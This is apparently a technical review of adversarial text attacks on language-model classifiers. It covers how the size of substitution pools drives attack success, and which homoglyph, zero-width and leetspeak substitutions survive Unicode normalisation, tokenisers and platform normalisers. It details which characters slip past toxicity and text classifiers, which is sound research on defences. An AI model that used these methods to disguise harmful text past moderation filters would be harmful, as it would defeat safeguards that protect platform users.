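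Suppose each candidate for a word has the same independent chance q of flipping the label. The chance that at least one of k candidates does so is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.02, the chance that at least one candidate succeeds is 9.6% for five candidates, 63.6% for 50 and 86.7% for 100. The first candidate adds two percentage points, the 50th adds about 0.7 and the 100th about 0.3. An extra candidate helps only if all the earlier ones have failed, which becomes less likely as the pool grows.

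Real candidates are not independent, because neighbours in an embedding space tend to resemble each other as well as the original word. If "pricey" doesn't change the label, "pricy" probably won't either. If 50 candidates fall into ten groups and every word in a group has the same effect, the chance of success is only 18.3%, the same as for ten independent candidates.

Candidates also differ in quality. An attacker usually adds the nearest words first, so enlarging the pool mostly adds words further from the original meaning. These may be more likely to flip the label because they change what the text says. Suppose the five nearest words are good synonyms, each with a 2% chance of flipping the label, and the next 45 are unsuitable, each with a 5% chance. Growing the pool from five words to 50 would raise the reported success rate from 9.6% to 91%, but the attack would find no more genuine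 errors, because the chance that a good synonym flips the label would still be 9.6%.

### Varying the number of candidates

The main experiments on pool size used classifiers from 2022 or earlier. Li and colleagues varied K, the number of predictions that BERT-Attack takes from its language model, and found that the success rate rose with K. They concluded that the extra candidates were all reasonable because the similarity between original and altered sentences fell by less than 2%. The similarity scores are weak evidence for this, since they came from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which scores antonyms about the same as synonyms.

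In another test, they replaced the fixed number of candidates with a probability threshold, which removed words to which the language model assigned a low probability. On IMDB reviews, this raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 11.4% to 12.4%, so the unlikely words had contributed a little to the attack's success. The average number of queries fell by only about 3%, from 454 to 440.

Removing all candidates for some words had a somewhat larger effect. BERT-Attack normally builds candidates for rare words out of word pieces. When Li and colleagues made it skip those words, after-attack accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp reviews and from 11.9% to 14.7% on an entailment dataset.

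SemAttack's success rate also rose with the size of its pools, in both English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues used perplexity to measure how fluent the altered texts were. Perplexity is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model, but it doesn't measure whether the text has kept its meaning. As the pools grew, perplexity fell in English and stayed about the same in Chinese. Adding candidates doesn't necessarily make a text less fluent, because a larger pool can contain a word that fits the sentence better.

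The kind of candidate can matter more than the number. The table gives the average size of each SemAttack pool and the success rate on Yelp reviews with white-box access.

| Pool | Candidates per word | Success against BERT | Success against an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 5.03 | 42.4% | 67.2% |
| WordNet synonyms | 2.38 | 84.6% | 47.9% |
| Contextual neighbours | 4.46 | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| All three | 11.87 | 97.6% | 88.1% |

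Attacks using WordNet synonyms succeeded against BERT twice as often as attacks using typos, even though the WordNet pools were less than half the size. Typos did better than WordNet synonyms against the LSTM. Combining the pools raised the success rate against both models, especially when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. Against BERT, contextual neighbours alone forced the chosen label in 79.7% of cases, and the combined pools did so in 93.8%.

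A pool can still be too small, whatever its quality. For Chinese news headlines, WordNet supplied an average of 0.27 candidates, so most pools must have been empty. Attacks using WordNet succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for those using contextual neighbours, which supplied about 17 candidates on average.

Comparing different attacks gives less reliable evidence about pool size. When the attacker could see only BERT's scores, BERT-Attack succeeded on 95.4% of Yelp reviews and SemAttack with all its pools on 67.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to BERT-Attack's 48 candidates per word. But much of it probably arose because BERT-Attack queried the target model directly, while SemAttack altered texts to fool a copy trained to imitate the target, then used those texts on the target itself. SemAttack succeeded more often against the LSTM despite its smaller pools (74.1%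 versus 65.0%), but it changed 30.6% of the words, compared with 2.2% for BERT-Attack.

Larger pools also did not help SemAttack fool models it had never queried. The researchers gave DeBERTa, a later and larger model, entailment examples altered to mislead BERT. Texts with typos misled DeBERTa's largest version 90.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for texts from the combined pools. Typos had fooled BERT on at most about a fifth of the examples, so the 90.5% presumably covers only texts on which the attack had already worked. The two rates may therefore come from different sets of texts, which would make the comparison uneven.

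### A defence that weakens as the pool grows

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) tests pools of different sizes against an ordinary BERT classifier and a defended one. The defence makes several copies of each incoming text, hides random words in each copy and inserts extra blanks. A masked language model fills the gaps, and the system averages the classifier's scores over all the copies. Filling the gaps replaces some of the attacker's words and changes the context of the others. In the main version, the same model fills the gaps and classifies the text, after extra training on slightly shifted word vectors.

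The table gives accuracy under TextFooler with 12 and 50 candidates per word. "Purified" means that the model used the defence.

| Texts and model | Before the attack | 12 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, BERT | 94.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% |
| IMDB reviews, BERT, purified | 93.0% | 81.5% | 51.0% |
| News, BERT | 92.0% | 32.8% | 19.4% |
| News, BERT, purified | 90.6% | 61.5% | 34.9% |

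On film reviews, the larger pools raised the success rate from 78% to 97% against ordinary BERT and from 12% to 45% against the defended model. This is consistent with the formula above. A dozen candidates are nearly enough when each has a good chance of working, but if each has only a small chance, success keeps rising as the pool grows well beyond that.

The formula is also a rough check on whether the candidates behave independently. If they did, and all texts were equally easy to attack, a success rate of s with 12 candidates would rise to 1 − (1 − s)^(50/12) with 50. For the defended model on film reviews, this predicts 42%, close to the 45% observed. For news, it predicts 99% without the defence and 80% with it, but the observed rates were 79% and 61%. Some news items apparently resist substitution however many candidates the attack tries, so the close match on film reviews may be a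 coincidence.

Even six candidates per word were enough to defeat ordinary BERT, but the defended model withstood attacks with pools of that size. This result comes from a smaller test, apparently of 100 texts, and samples that small are noisy. In another test on 100 film reviews, ordinary BERT's accuracy with 12 candidates was 10%, half the figure in the main experiment.

The same small test shows that the defence depends on averaging. The full defended model kept an accuracy of 86% against TextFooler with 12 candidates. Accuracy fell to 63% with only one repaired copy, and to 42% when the inserted blanks were left out as well. A defence that relies on random changes may also be more vulnerable to large pools because its scores vary from query to query, so each additional candidate gives the attacker another chance to benefit from a poor repair.

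Pool size also affects how well other defences work. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that shifts word vectors instead of replacing words. With this defence, BERT's accuracy on film reviews under attack was 30.2% with 12 candidates and 7.3% with 50. Li, Song and Qiu argue that large pools damage the text and that attacks should use tighter limits. In one film review, TextFooler failed to fool the defended model even after producing "I know the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless".

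### Stricter filters as smaller pools

Stricter filters also shrink the effective pool. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* measured the effect on success rates against BERT by comparing TextFooler with the stricter version described earlier, and then removing that version's filters one at a time.

| Filters | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
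| Original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All strict filters | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict, without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Strict, without the sentence check | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Strict, without the word-similarity floor | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word-similarity floor had by far the largest effect. Removing it restored most of the attack's success even with the other strict filters in place. The grammar check made little difference, probably because the other two filters had already removed most of the words it would have rejected.

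The stricter filters produced better texts. People rated how well the changes preserved the meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18, depending on the dataset. The altered texts were also harder to detect. When people judged whether a short film review was real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time for the original attack and 58.8% for the strict one, where guessing would give 50%. But from 9,595 training reviews, the strict attack produced only 825 adversarial texts, compared with 7,382 for the original.

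*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* then replaced TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues while keeping the filters fixed. On short film reviews, the genetic search raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% with the original filters and from 10.6% to 12.0% with the strict ones. The strict filters lowered the success rate by about 80 points, while changing the search raised it by at most four. TextFooler had reported higher success than the genetic attack, and the study attributes this to TextFooler's looser filters.

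The strict filters shrank the pools so much that greedy search had only a handful of candidates left to test in each review. It used 27 queries per review, down from 77 with the original filters, and about 20 of those 27 went to ranking the words, since ranking takes one query per word and the reviews average about 20 words. The genetic search used more queries with the strict filters (4,432, up from 3,226), presumably because it failed more often and ran for its full number of generations.

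### Changing the pool or the search

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, kept the search fixed and changed the source of the candidates. On short film reviews, the embedding pools of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 3.3 candidates per word, and greedy search against BERT succeeded on 56.2% of the reviews. With WordNet, the average was 3.1 candidates and the success rate was 64.6%. With HowNet, they were 11.0 and 74.8%. HowNet's larger pools did best, but WordNet beat the embedding pools with slightly fewer candidates. The three sources ranked in the same order by success rate on longer reviews and entailment sentences, and against an LSTM.

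The study illustrates these differences with the word "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish". The embedding pool contained "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake". WordNet had no synonyms. HowNet supplied 63 candidates, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham", and Zang and colleagues consider many of them appropriate. These substitutions would leave the sentiment of the sentence unchanged, but replacing "pie" with "popcorn" changes its meaning.

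In the same study, the success rates for embedding pools with one search method match those for HowNet pools with another to two decimal places in all six tests. One of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error, so the greedy search results are safer to use.

Zang and colleagues also enlarged the embedding pools by loosening their filters. With genetic search, success against BERT on short film reviews rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful texts that human readers still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all attacks that both fooled BERT and kept the label. This share went from about 49% to 47%, so the larger pools added no genuine successes. Against the LSTM, it rose from 44% to 54%, so the extra candidates did help there. The human judgments cover only 200 texts for each attack, so small differences could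 be chance.

HowNet's larger pools look better by this measure. Combined with the study's own search, particle swarm optimisation, they succeeded on 91.2% of the reviews against BERT. Readers gave the original label to 72.0% of the successful texts, so about 66% of all attacks both fooled the model and kept their label for readers. Particle swarm optimisation maintains a population of texts and repeatedly moves each one towards the best texts found so far. Because the search differed as well, the improvement can't be attributed to the pools alone.

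Yoo and colleagues crossed several searches with three kinds of pool. For BERT on short film reviews, the success rates were:

| Search | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, words in random order | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| One pass, words ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Plain greedy | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% |
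| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% |

With embedding neighbours, the choice of search hardly mattered. The genetic search also reached 21.8%, and since three such different methods reached the same rate, they had probably found nearly all the successful attacks the pool allows. HowNet's pools allowed many more, and the success rates of the worst and best searches differed by over 33 percentage points. A better search therefore helps most when the effective pools are large.

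In the same table, no search method made up for a poor pool. Even the best result with embedding neighbours was less than half the worst result with HowNet. Some of the difference between the columns may come from the filters, which were not identical. Only the embedding pools had to meet a minimum word similarity, and the WordNet pools used a different sentence check.

A thorough search can also require many more queries to achieve its extra success. On Yelp reviews with HowNet pools, particle swarm search succeeded 96.6% of the time and used an average of 62,346 queries per review, while ranked greedy search succeeded 91.9% of the time and used an average of 364.

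### Pools of characters

The number of possible altered texts grows even faster with the size of a character pool than with the size of a word pool, because a text has more characters than words. An eight-letter word with one look-alike for each letter has 2⁸ = 256 possible spellings. With 20 look-alikes for each letter, it has 21⁸, or about 38 billion.

This variety did not help VIPER much. Its pool with one accented version of each letter did about as much damage as its name-based pool with up to 20 candidates. VIPER never queries the target model, so a larger pool gives it no additional attempts, and variety adds little when all the replacements are equally unfamiliar to the model. A larger pool could still help against a defender who has learned to reverse the one fixed replacement for each letter.

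An attack that does query the model benefits from a larger pool but needs more queries to search it. A text of 200 characters with 100 candidates for each position allows 20,000 single replacements, and the attacker would have to test them again after each change. Charmer, a character-level attack from 2024, needs fewer queries because it limits the positions. It first puts a test character at each position to see where a change does the most harm, then tries the full set of characters only at the most promising positions. If it kept 20 of the 200 positions, it would need 200 queries for the first step and 2,000 for the second, about a ninth of the 20,000 needed to test every replacement.

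An attacker can also shrink the pool. In 2025, researchers found that an attack on language-model prompts was almost as successful with a much smaller pool of tokens.

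## Which look-alike characters does text normalisation remove?

A look-alike character can mislead a model only if it reaches the model. Many systems normalise a text before the model reads it, which can turn a look-alike back into the ordinary letter. Suppose an attacker replaces a character c with x, and the target applies a normaliser N. The normaliser cancels the replacement when

N(x) = N(c)

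The effective pool for c contains the candidates that still differ from c after both are normalised. Trying a cancelled candidate wastes a query, because the model receives the same input as it would without the attack.

The rule compares N(x) with N(c) rather than with c, so a normaliser can also cancel a replacement by changing the original character. A normaliser that turned every character into "a" would cancel every replacement in every pool, but the model could no longer classify anything. A small effective pool is therefore of little use unless the normaliser leaves ordinary text largely intact.

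Normalisation can still map two surviving candidates to the same text. If N(x₁) = N(x₂), the model receives the same input for both, so an attacker who has tried one gains nothing by trying the other.

### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), an annex to the Unicode standard, defines four standard forms of text, based on two kinds of equivalence between characters.

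Canonically equivalent characters are different ways of storing the same character, and they should always look and behave the same. The letter á can be stored as the single code point U+00E1 or as a plain "a" followed by U+0301, a combining accent that appears over the letter before it. The ohm sign and the Greek capital omega are also canonically equivalent.

Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that stand for the same underlying character or sequence but may look different, such as ⁹ and 9, ¼ and 1/4, or the ligature ﬁ and the letters "fi". Full-width letters, which fill the same square space as a Chinese character, are compatibility equivalents of ordinary letters.

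To normalise a text, a program first splits every character into its parts until none can be split further. It then puts the accents on each letter into a fixed order, because the same two accents can otherwise be stored in either order. NFD and NFKD use only these two steps. NFC and NFKC add a third, which joins letters and accents into single code points where Unicode provides them. The K marks the forms that use compatibility equivalence as well as canonical equivalence.

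| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| á, one code point | a + accent | á | a + accent | á |
| a + accent, two code points | a + accent | á | a + accent | á |
| Full-width ａ | ａ | ａ | a | a |
| Ligature ﬁ | ﬁ | ﬁ | fi | fi |
| Cyrillic а | а | а | а | а |

NFC leaves a full-width ａ followed by a combining acute accent unchanged, because Unicode has no single code point for the pair. NFKC replaces the full-width letter with a plain "a" and then combines it with the accent to give á.

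### A pool for the letter "a"

Suppose an attacker's pool for "a" holds six candidates: an accented letter, a full-width letter, a Cyrillic letter, the Latin alpha used in phonetic writing, and two symbols from leetspeak, the online practice of replacing letters with digits and signs. The table shows what each of five normalisers does to them. The confusables column follows Unicode's procedure for using its confusables table, and the leetspeak column assumes a short hand-written list that turns "@" and "4" into "a".

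| Candidate | NFC | NFKC | NFKD, accents removed | Confusables mapping | Leetspeak mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| á (U+00E1) | survives | survives | cancelled | survives | survives |
| ａ (U+FF41) | survives | cancelled | cancelled | cancelled | survives |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | survives | survives | survives | cancelled | survives |
| Latin alpha ɑ (U+0251) | survives | survives | survives | cancelled | survives |
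| @ (U+0040) | survives | survives | survives | survives | cancelled |
| 4 (U+0034) | survives | survives | survives | survives | cancelled |
| Effective pool | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

NFC converts none of the six characters to a plain "a" because none is canonically equivalent to it. NFKC converts only the full-width letter. *Unicode Character "l" U+FF4C Fullwidth Latin Small Letter L*, a page of reference data, shows the same pattern for "l": the full-width form has a decomposition of type "wide" to the ordinary letter, and NFC leaves it unchanged.

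None of the four forms turns á into plain "a", since an accent can distinguish one letter or word from another. To do that, the normaliser has to decompose the text and then delete the combining accents, which the standard forms don't do. Even this extra step misses some letters that people would describe as accented. The ɇ in the earlier example "tɇrrible" has no decomposition, so its stroke remains.

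The symbols "@" and "4" belong to ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters that includes the English letters and digits. According to the Unicode Consortium, all four normalisation forms leave ASCII text unchanged, so only a separate list can deal with leetspeak. But a simple list also turns "4 stars" into "a stars", and it can replace "1" with only one letter, although "1" stands for "i" in "1diot" and for "l" in "foo1".

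The last three normalisers together would remove all six candidates, but a real pool can be larger. DOKK's *confusable_homoglyphs*, the manual for a Python library, lists 23 look-alikes for "a" and 29 for "p". NFKC turns 14 of the 23 into a plain "a" (the full-width letter and 13 mathematical styles such as bold and italic). It turns another five, all mathematical styles of the Greek α, into an ordinary α. That leaves the attacker four distinct characters: Greek α, Cyrillic а, Latin alpha and a similar symbol from the programming language APL.

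Four candidates may be enough for an attacker, since VIPER did serious damage with only one per letter. A defender has to remove every candidate that readers will accept, or at least enough that the attacker struggles to find letters to change.

### How much of the confusables table NFKC covers

*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the software developer paultendo, describes a script that applies NFKC to each look-alike in the confusables table and converts the result to lower case. The script's totals imply that the table matches 1,402 single characters to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC converted 766 of them, or about 55%, to the matching letter or digit, while 605 still didn't become a letter or digit.

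NFKC and the confusables table give different answers for the other 31 characters. Sixteen are styled or full-width versions of a capital "I", which the table matches to a lower-case "l" because the two look alike. Fourteen are styled zeros and ones, which the table matches to "o" and "l". The last is the long s (ſ) used in eighteenth-century printing. The table matches it to "f" because they look similar, while NFKC converts it to the modern form of the same letter, "s".

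paultendo considers these 31 harmless if NFKC runs first, because a later check against the table will never encounter them. That is reasonable for the blocklist of user names described in the post, but it doesn't hold for attacks on text. If an attacker writes "fun" with a long s, many readers will still see "fun", and NFKC will hand the model "sun". The replacement survives the normaliser, since N(ſ) is "s" and N(f) is "f", and it now looks like an ordinary English word.

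The post also says that the filtering reduces the table from about 6,565 entries to 613. This overstates how much NFKC removes, because most of the reduction comes from leaving out entries that don't match a single character to a Latin letter or digit. The counts use Unicode 16.0 data. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026) accompanies version 18.0, so current totals may differ somewhat.

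### Why NFKC leaves Cyrillic letters alone

Two characters are compatibility equivalent when they represent the same underlying character, and looking alike isn't enough. The full-width ａ is the Latin letter "a" in a wider shape. The Cyrillic а looks like the Latin letter but belongs to another alphabet, so Unicode gives it no decomposition.

Merging such letters would damage ordinary text. *Confusable Detection*, translit's documentation of a look-alike library, gives the example of the Cyrillic Н, which looks like a Latin "H" but stands for the sound "n" and has the lower-case form н. If NFKC turned it into a Latin "H", software that then converted a Russian word to lower case would produce an "h" instead of an н.

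Digits from other scripts cause a similar problem. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of the Bengali digit four, ৪, which people can mistake for an 8. NFKC leaves it unchanged. If a normaliser converted digits by value, an attacked question about a "৪-gallon jug" would become one about a "4-gallon jug", though an English reader sees an 8. Converting by shape would correctly give 8 in this question, but it would change the value of a genuine Bengali number.

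Future versions of NFKC won't replace these letters either. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that text made up of existing characters will always normalise to the same result, because databases and other systems rely on that stability.

### What a skeleton is for

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39) covers characters that look alike, mainly in identifiers such as user names and web addresses, where a fraudster may register a name that looks like someone else's. Software detects this by converting each name to a skeleton, which replaces look-alike characters with a shared representative character. The standard treats two names as confusable if they have the same skeleton.

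For text that runs from left to right, the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the text to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
2. Delete the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable in display, including zero-width characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its representative from the confusables table.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The first step lets the table work on accented letters. For example, it separates the Cyrillic ӑ into а and a curved accent, and the table then replaces the а with a Latin "a". No step deletes the accent, so á remains in the pool above.

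If the text contains right-to-left characters or controls, the program first puts the characters in the order a screen would show them. This should also undo the reordering attack of Boucher and colleagues, which uses control characters to make the stored order differ from the displayed order.

"paypal" and the same name with a Cyrillic letter in place of each "a" both have the skeleton "paypal". The capital "I" in "paypaI" becomes an "l", so the procedure would also catch the web address that fraudsters used in 2000.

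The same replacement makes skeletons unsuitable as input to a language model. The sentence "I am 11 minutes late" would become "l arn ll rninutes late". In a worked example in the standard, the digit 1 becomes a lower-case "l", and Unicode's table maps every capital "I" to the same letter. The table also links "m" with the pair "rn", and because each line starts from a single character, the replacement has to run from "m" to "rn". In a report of a possible bug in a look-alike library, michaelbutler found "rn" as the only entry for "m" and "vv" as the only entry for "w".

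This does no harm when a program compares two skeletons, since it changes both names in the same way. But a classifier would have to read "arn" and "rninutes" in every text, attacked or not. The Unicode Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", and describes the output as a hodgepodge of scripts unfit to show to users. A skeleton can also change when the Consortium revises the table, so a model trained on one version's skeletons might receive unfamiliar input after an update.

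The table is also somewhat too inclusive by design. If X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, the table treats X and Z as confusable even when they look less alike. This keeps comparison fast because each character needs only one representative.

### A narrower mapping for ordinary text

A defender can keep the useful part of the table by leaving out every entry that replaces an ASCII character. "I", "1" and "m" then stay as they are, while Cyrillic а and Latin alpha still become "a". The library translit offers normalisation as well as detection, and lets the developer choose a target script.

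Even the narrower mapping would put Latin letters into Russian words, so it needs a rule for when to apply. A defender could use it only on words that mix scripts. The Unicode Consortium defines a test for this, which checks whether all the characters in a word can belong to the same script. "Circle" written with a Cyrillic С, с and е among Latin letters fails the test. The all-Cyrillic "СігсӀе" looks much the same but passes, so a defender who expects English may want to flag any Cyrillic word.

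The test also accepts "Circle" written with mathematical letters, because Unicode assigns those to no particular script. NFKC converts them to ordinary letters, so each method catches some substitutions that the other misses. Neither catches "Circ1e" or Latin alpha, which belongs to the Latin script and has no decomposition. A mapping that always converts Latin alpha to "a" would catch that substitution and rarely alter ordinary English text, where hardly anything but phonetic notation uses the letter.

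Harmless text can also mix scripts, as in the Consortium's examples "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE". Replacing the λ with a letter it resembles would probably not help a model much, because a reader takes the λ for an "A".

### Zero-width characters and the order of steps

An attacker can also insert characters with no width on the screen, such as the zero-width space (U+200B). As with a substitution, a normaliser cancels the insertion if it gives the same output for the altered and original texts. None of the four normal forms removes a zero-width space, but the skeleton procedure does.

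In English, a normaliser can usually delete zero-width characters between letters without loss, but some languages need them. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "names of", but means "a letter" when written with a zero-width non-joiner, a character that stops two neighbouring letters from connecting. In Sinhala, deleting a zero-width joiner spoils the appearance of the name "Sri Lanka". The Consortium therefore recommends allowing these two characters only where they affect how letters join, which they never do between two English letters.

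Invisible characters can also interfere with other normalisation steps. If an attacker puts one between an "a" and a combining accent, NFC can't join the two into á. Deleting the invisible character afterwards leaves two code points instead of the single á, so the normaliser has to apply NFC again.

The order also matters for leetspeak. If a normaliser applies a substitution list containing only the ordinary "@" before NFKC, it misses a full-width ＠. NFKC then turns ＠ into "@", which reaches the model. If NFKC runs first, ＠ becomes "@" and the list then changes it to "a". The same applies to a superscript or circled 4.

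Lower-casing is harder to place because either order causes errors with the full confusables mapping. If lower-casing runs first, a capital "I" safely becomes "i" instead of "l", but an attacker can write "Hate" with a Cyrillic "Н", which becomes "н" and no longer resembles an "h". If the mapping runs first, the "Н" becomes a Latin "H" and then "h", but every genuine capital "I" becomes an "l". The narrower mapping leaves the ASCII "I" unchanged, so it can safely run before lower-casing.

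For English text, a sensible order is to delete zero-width characters, apply NFKC, apply the narrower mapping, convert to lower case if the model needs it, and use a leetspeak list last, if at all. To remove accents too, a defender can use NFKD instead of NFKC and delete the accents before applying the mapping. This order still turns a long s into "s" even when an attacker used it to look like "f". No order fixes this, because the correct letter depends on whether the text is an attack or an old book.

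### Cleaning built into tokenisers

Some tokenisers do part of this normalisation themselves. The tokeniser of uncased BERT deletes invisible control and formatting characters, converts the text to lower case, applies NFD and removes combining accents. It therefore turns á into a, just as it turned the ê in "têrrible" into e. It leaves the full-width ａ unchanged because it uses NFD, not NFKD. It also treats "@" as punctuation and splits the word there, so "b@d" becomes three separate pieces before any vocabulary lookup. The cased version of BERT normally keeps accents.

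SentencePiece, a tokeniser library from Google, applies a variant of NFKC by default. T5, a Google language model from 2019, uses this setting. The setting replaces the full-width letter with the ordinary one but keeps the accented letter, the opposite of uncased BERT. It also turns a zero-width space into an ordinary space, so a word containing one reaches the model as two words, much like the "f oolish" that TextBugger produces by inserting a visible space.

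Developers can switch this cleaning off, as Meta did for Llama 2. Byte-level tokenisers such as those of GPT-2 and RoBERTa also leave characters unchanged. Qwen2.5, one of the small language models in the PivotAttack tests, has a byte-level tokeniser that applies NFC first. NFC merges the two ways of storing á but doesn't turn any character in the pool for "a" back into "a".

| Tokeniser | Cancelled in the pool for "a" | Zero-width space |
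|---|---|---|
| Uncased BERT | á | deleted |
| SentencePiece, default rules | ａ | becomes an ordinary space |
| SentencePiece, cleaning off | none | stays |
| GPT-2 and RoBERTa | none | stays |
| Qwen2.5 | none | stays |

None of them removes Cyrillic а or Latin alpha, the two candidates readers are least likely to notice. This fits the October 2026 results for the RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text, whose tokeniser passes every homoglyph on to the model. To remove such letters, a developer has to map them to the letters they resemble before tokenisation.

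A character that survives normalisation doesn't always cause an error, because some models, including the large chatbots of 2026, can often identify the letter it stands for. For these models, the effective pool is an upper limit on the number of replacements that can cause errors.

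## How well does normalisation work in tests, and what does it cost?

Eger and colleagues, who built the VIPER attack, also tested defences against it. The simplest is rule-based recovery, which replaces every unusual character with the English letter or punctuation mark whose picture is most similar, so ĉ becomes "c" before the text reaches the model.

When VIPER drew from ECES, the pool with one accented version of each letter, recovery brought performance nearly back to its level on clean text, however many characters had been changed. Recovery did less well against DCES, the pool based on Unicode names, because a rule that compares pictures is unlikely to turn Cyrillic и into "i" or to recognise a small raised letter.

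Two other defences, adversarial training and visual embeddings, change the model instead of the text. For adversarial training, Eger and colleagues let VIPER replace 20% of the characters in the training texts. Visual embeddings give the model a vector made from each character's picture, so "c" and "ĉ" start out similar. Together, the two defences beat recovery against DCES on three of the four tasks, but recovery did better on toxic comments.

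Combining visual embeddings with adversarial training worked better than using either alone. With half of the characters altered, adversarial training alone raised the part-of-speech tagger's accuracy by about 12 points, measured as a percentage of its clean score. Visual embeddings alone lowered it slightly, but the two together raised it by about 20 points. Training only on clean text doesn't require a model to use the visual similarity between "c" and "ĉ", and adding altered texts probably teaches it to do so. Even with both defences, chunking fell below 60% of its clean score when 90% of the characters were altered.

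The table shows how each defence handled the toxic comment whose combined rating VIPER cut from 3.29 to 0.11. The correct rating is 4.

| Version of the comment | No defence | Adversarial training | Visual embeddings | Both | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.29 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Altered with ECES | 0.11 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 2.05 | 3.57 |
| Altered with DCES | 0.82 | 1.18 | 3.36 | 3.16 | 1.69 |

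Recovery undid the ECES change completely, since the rating matches the original's. It only partly repaired the DCES version. It did not help with a second comment altered with DCES, which was rated 0.40 with recovery and 0.48 without any defence.

### A normaliser for online platforms

*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normaliser for social networks, where many people disguise words without knowing anything about machine learning. It reverses three kinds of change. To remove inserted characters, it splits the text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If a word has more than a set number and doesn't look like a web address, the normaliser removes the marks and joins the letters. To replace look-alikes, it uses fixed tables that map Unicode characters to keyboard characters. To restore censored words such as "k**l", it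 matches them against a list of common toxic terms, allowing any punctuation between the first and last letters.

The normaliser processes about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor. When a new disguise becomes popular, adding one function to the normaliser is quicker than collecting new examples and retraining every model.

The researchers used a public library of text alterations to test the normaliser on models that had already undergone adversarial training. The table gives the results for one hate-speech classifier, which scored 80.3 on clean text both with and without the normaliser.

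| Alteration | Score when attacked | Score after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters inserted | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| Punctuation inserted | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Spaces inserted | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Typing errors | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The normaliser almost fully reversed changes that put a rare character in the text. It did much worse when the attack used characters that are also common in ordinary text, such as spaces and full stops, because a program has to guess whether they belong there. The paper's description of the design includes keyboard look-alikes among the changes that the normaliser reverses, but its discussion of the results says they are not covered, and the scores are consistent with that.

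Normalisation lowered the scores of five models on clean text by at most 0.6 points, on three sets of entailment examples. However, all the texts were in English, which is the easiest case for a normaliser that turns foreign letters into English ones.

A more demanding test used 98 hateful texts disguised by security specialists. In the first half of the session, the specialists used tricks they knew from the internet. In the second half, they had the normaliser's code and tried to get around it. The classifiers' average score on these texts was 39.5% without the normaliser and 41.3% with it. Many of the disguises were typing errors and keyboard look-alikes, which the normaliser doesn't reverse. Bitton and colleagues conclude that the normaliser gives sufficient protection even against attackers who adapt, but a gain of 1.8 points is weak support for that. They also don't report the classifiers'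 scores on the undisguised texts, so it is unclear how much the disguises lowered the scores.

### Which attacks simple normalisation stops

Le, Lee and colleagues, in *Perturbations in the Wild*, compared four character-level attacks, including their own ANTHRO, which takes candidates from spellings people have used online. They added three normalisers one after another. The first removes accents, the second replaces homoglyphs with keyboard characters, and the third is NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. The attacks altered toxic texts so that they would pass as harmless. The researchers used 200 texts per dataset and repeated each test three times. The table shows the attacks' success rates against RoBERTa on toxic comments.

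| Attack | No normaliser | Accents removed | Homoglyphs replaced too | Spelling corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 100% | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 52% | 43% | 3% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 77% | 72% | 74% | 68% |
| ANTHRO | 84% | 77% | 82% | 80% |

VIPER used only accented letters in this test, so removing accents was enough to stop it. Even without a normaliser, its success rate against uncased BERT was only 8%, because that model's tokeniser already strips accents. DeepWordBug relied mainly on homoglyphs, so the second normaliser stopped it.

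TextBugger and ANTHRO kept most of their success after normalisation. When the normaliser reverses one of TextBugger's look-alike substitutions, the attack can still use its other edits. ANTHRO uses variants such as "dirrrty". Spelling correctors expect a misspelling to be within a few edits of the right word, and a writer can exceed that limit by repeating letters.

Averaged over both models and three datasets, the spelling corrector lowered TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 percentage points and ANTHRO's by 7.5. With all three normalisers in place, TextBugger still succeeded on 66.3% of texts and ANTHRO on 73.7%. Normalisation stopped the two attacks that depended on unusual characters but had much less effect on TextBugger and ANTHRO, which didn't depend on them.

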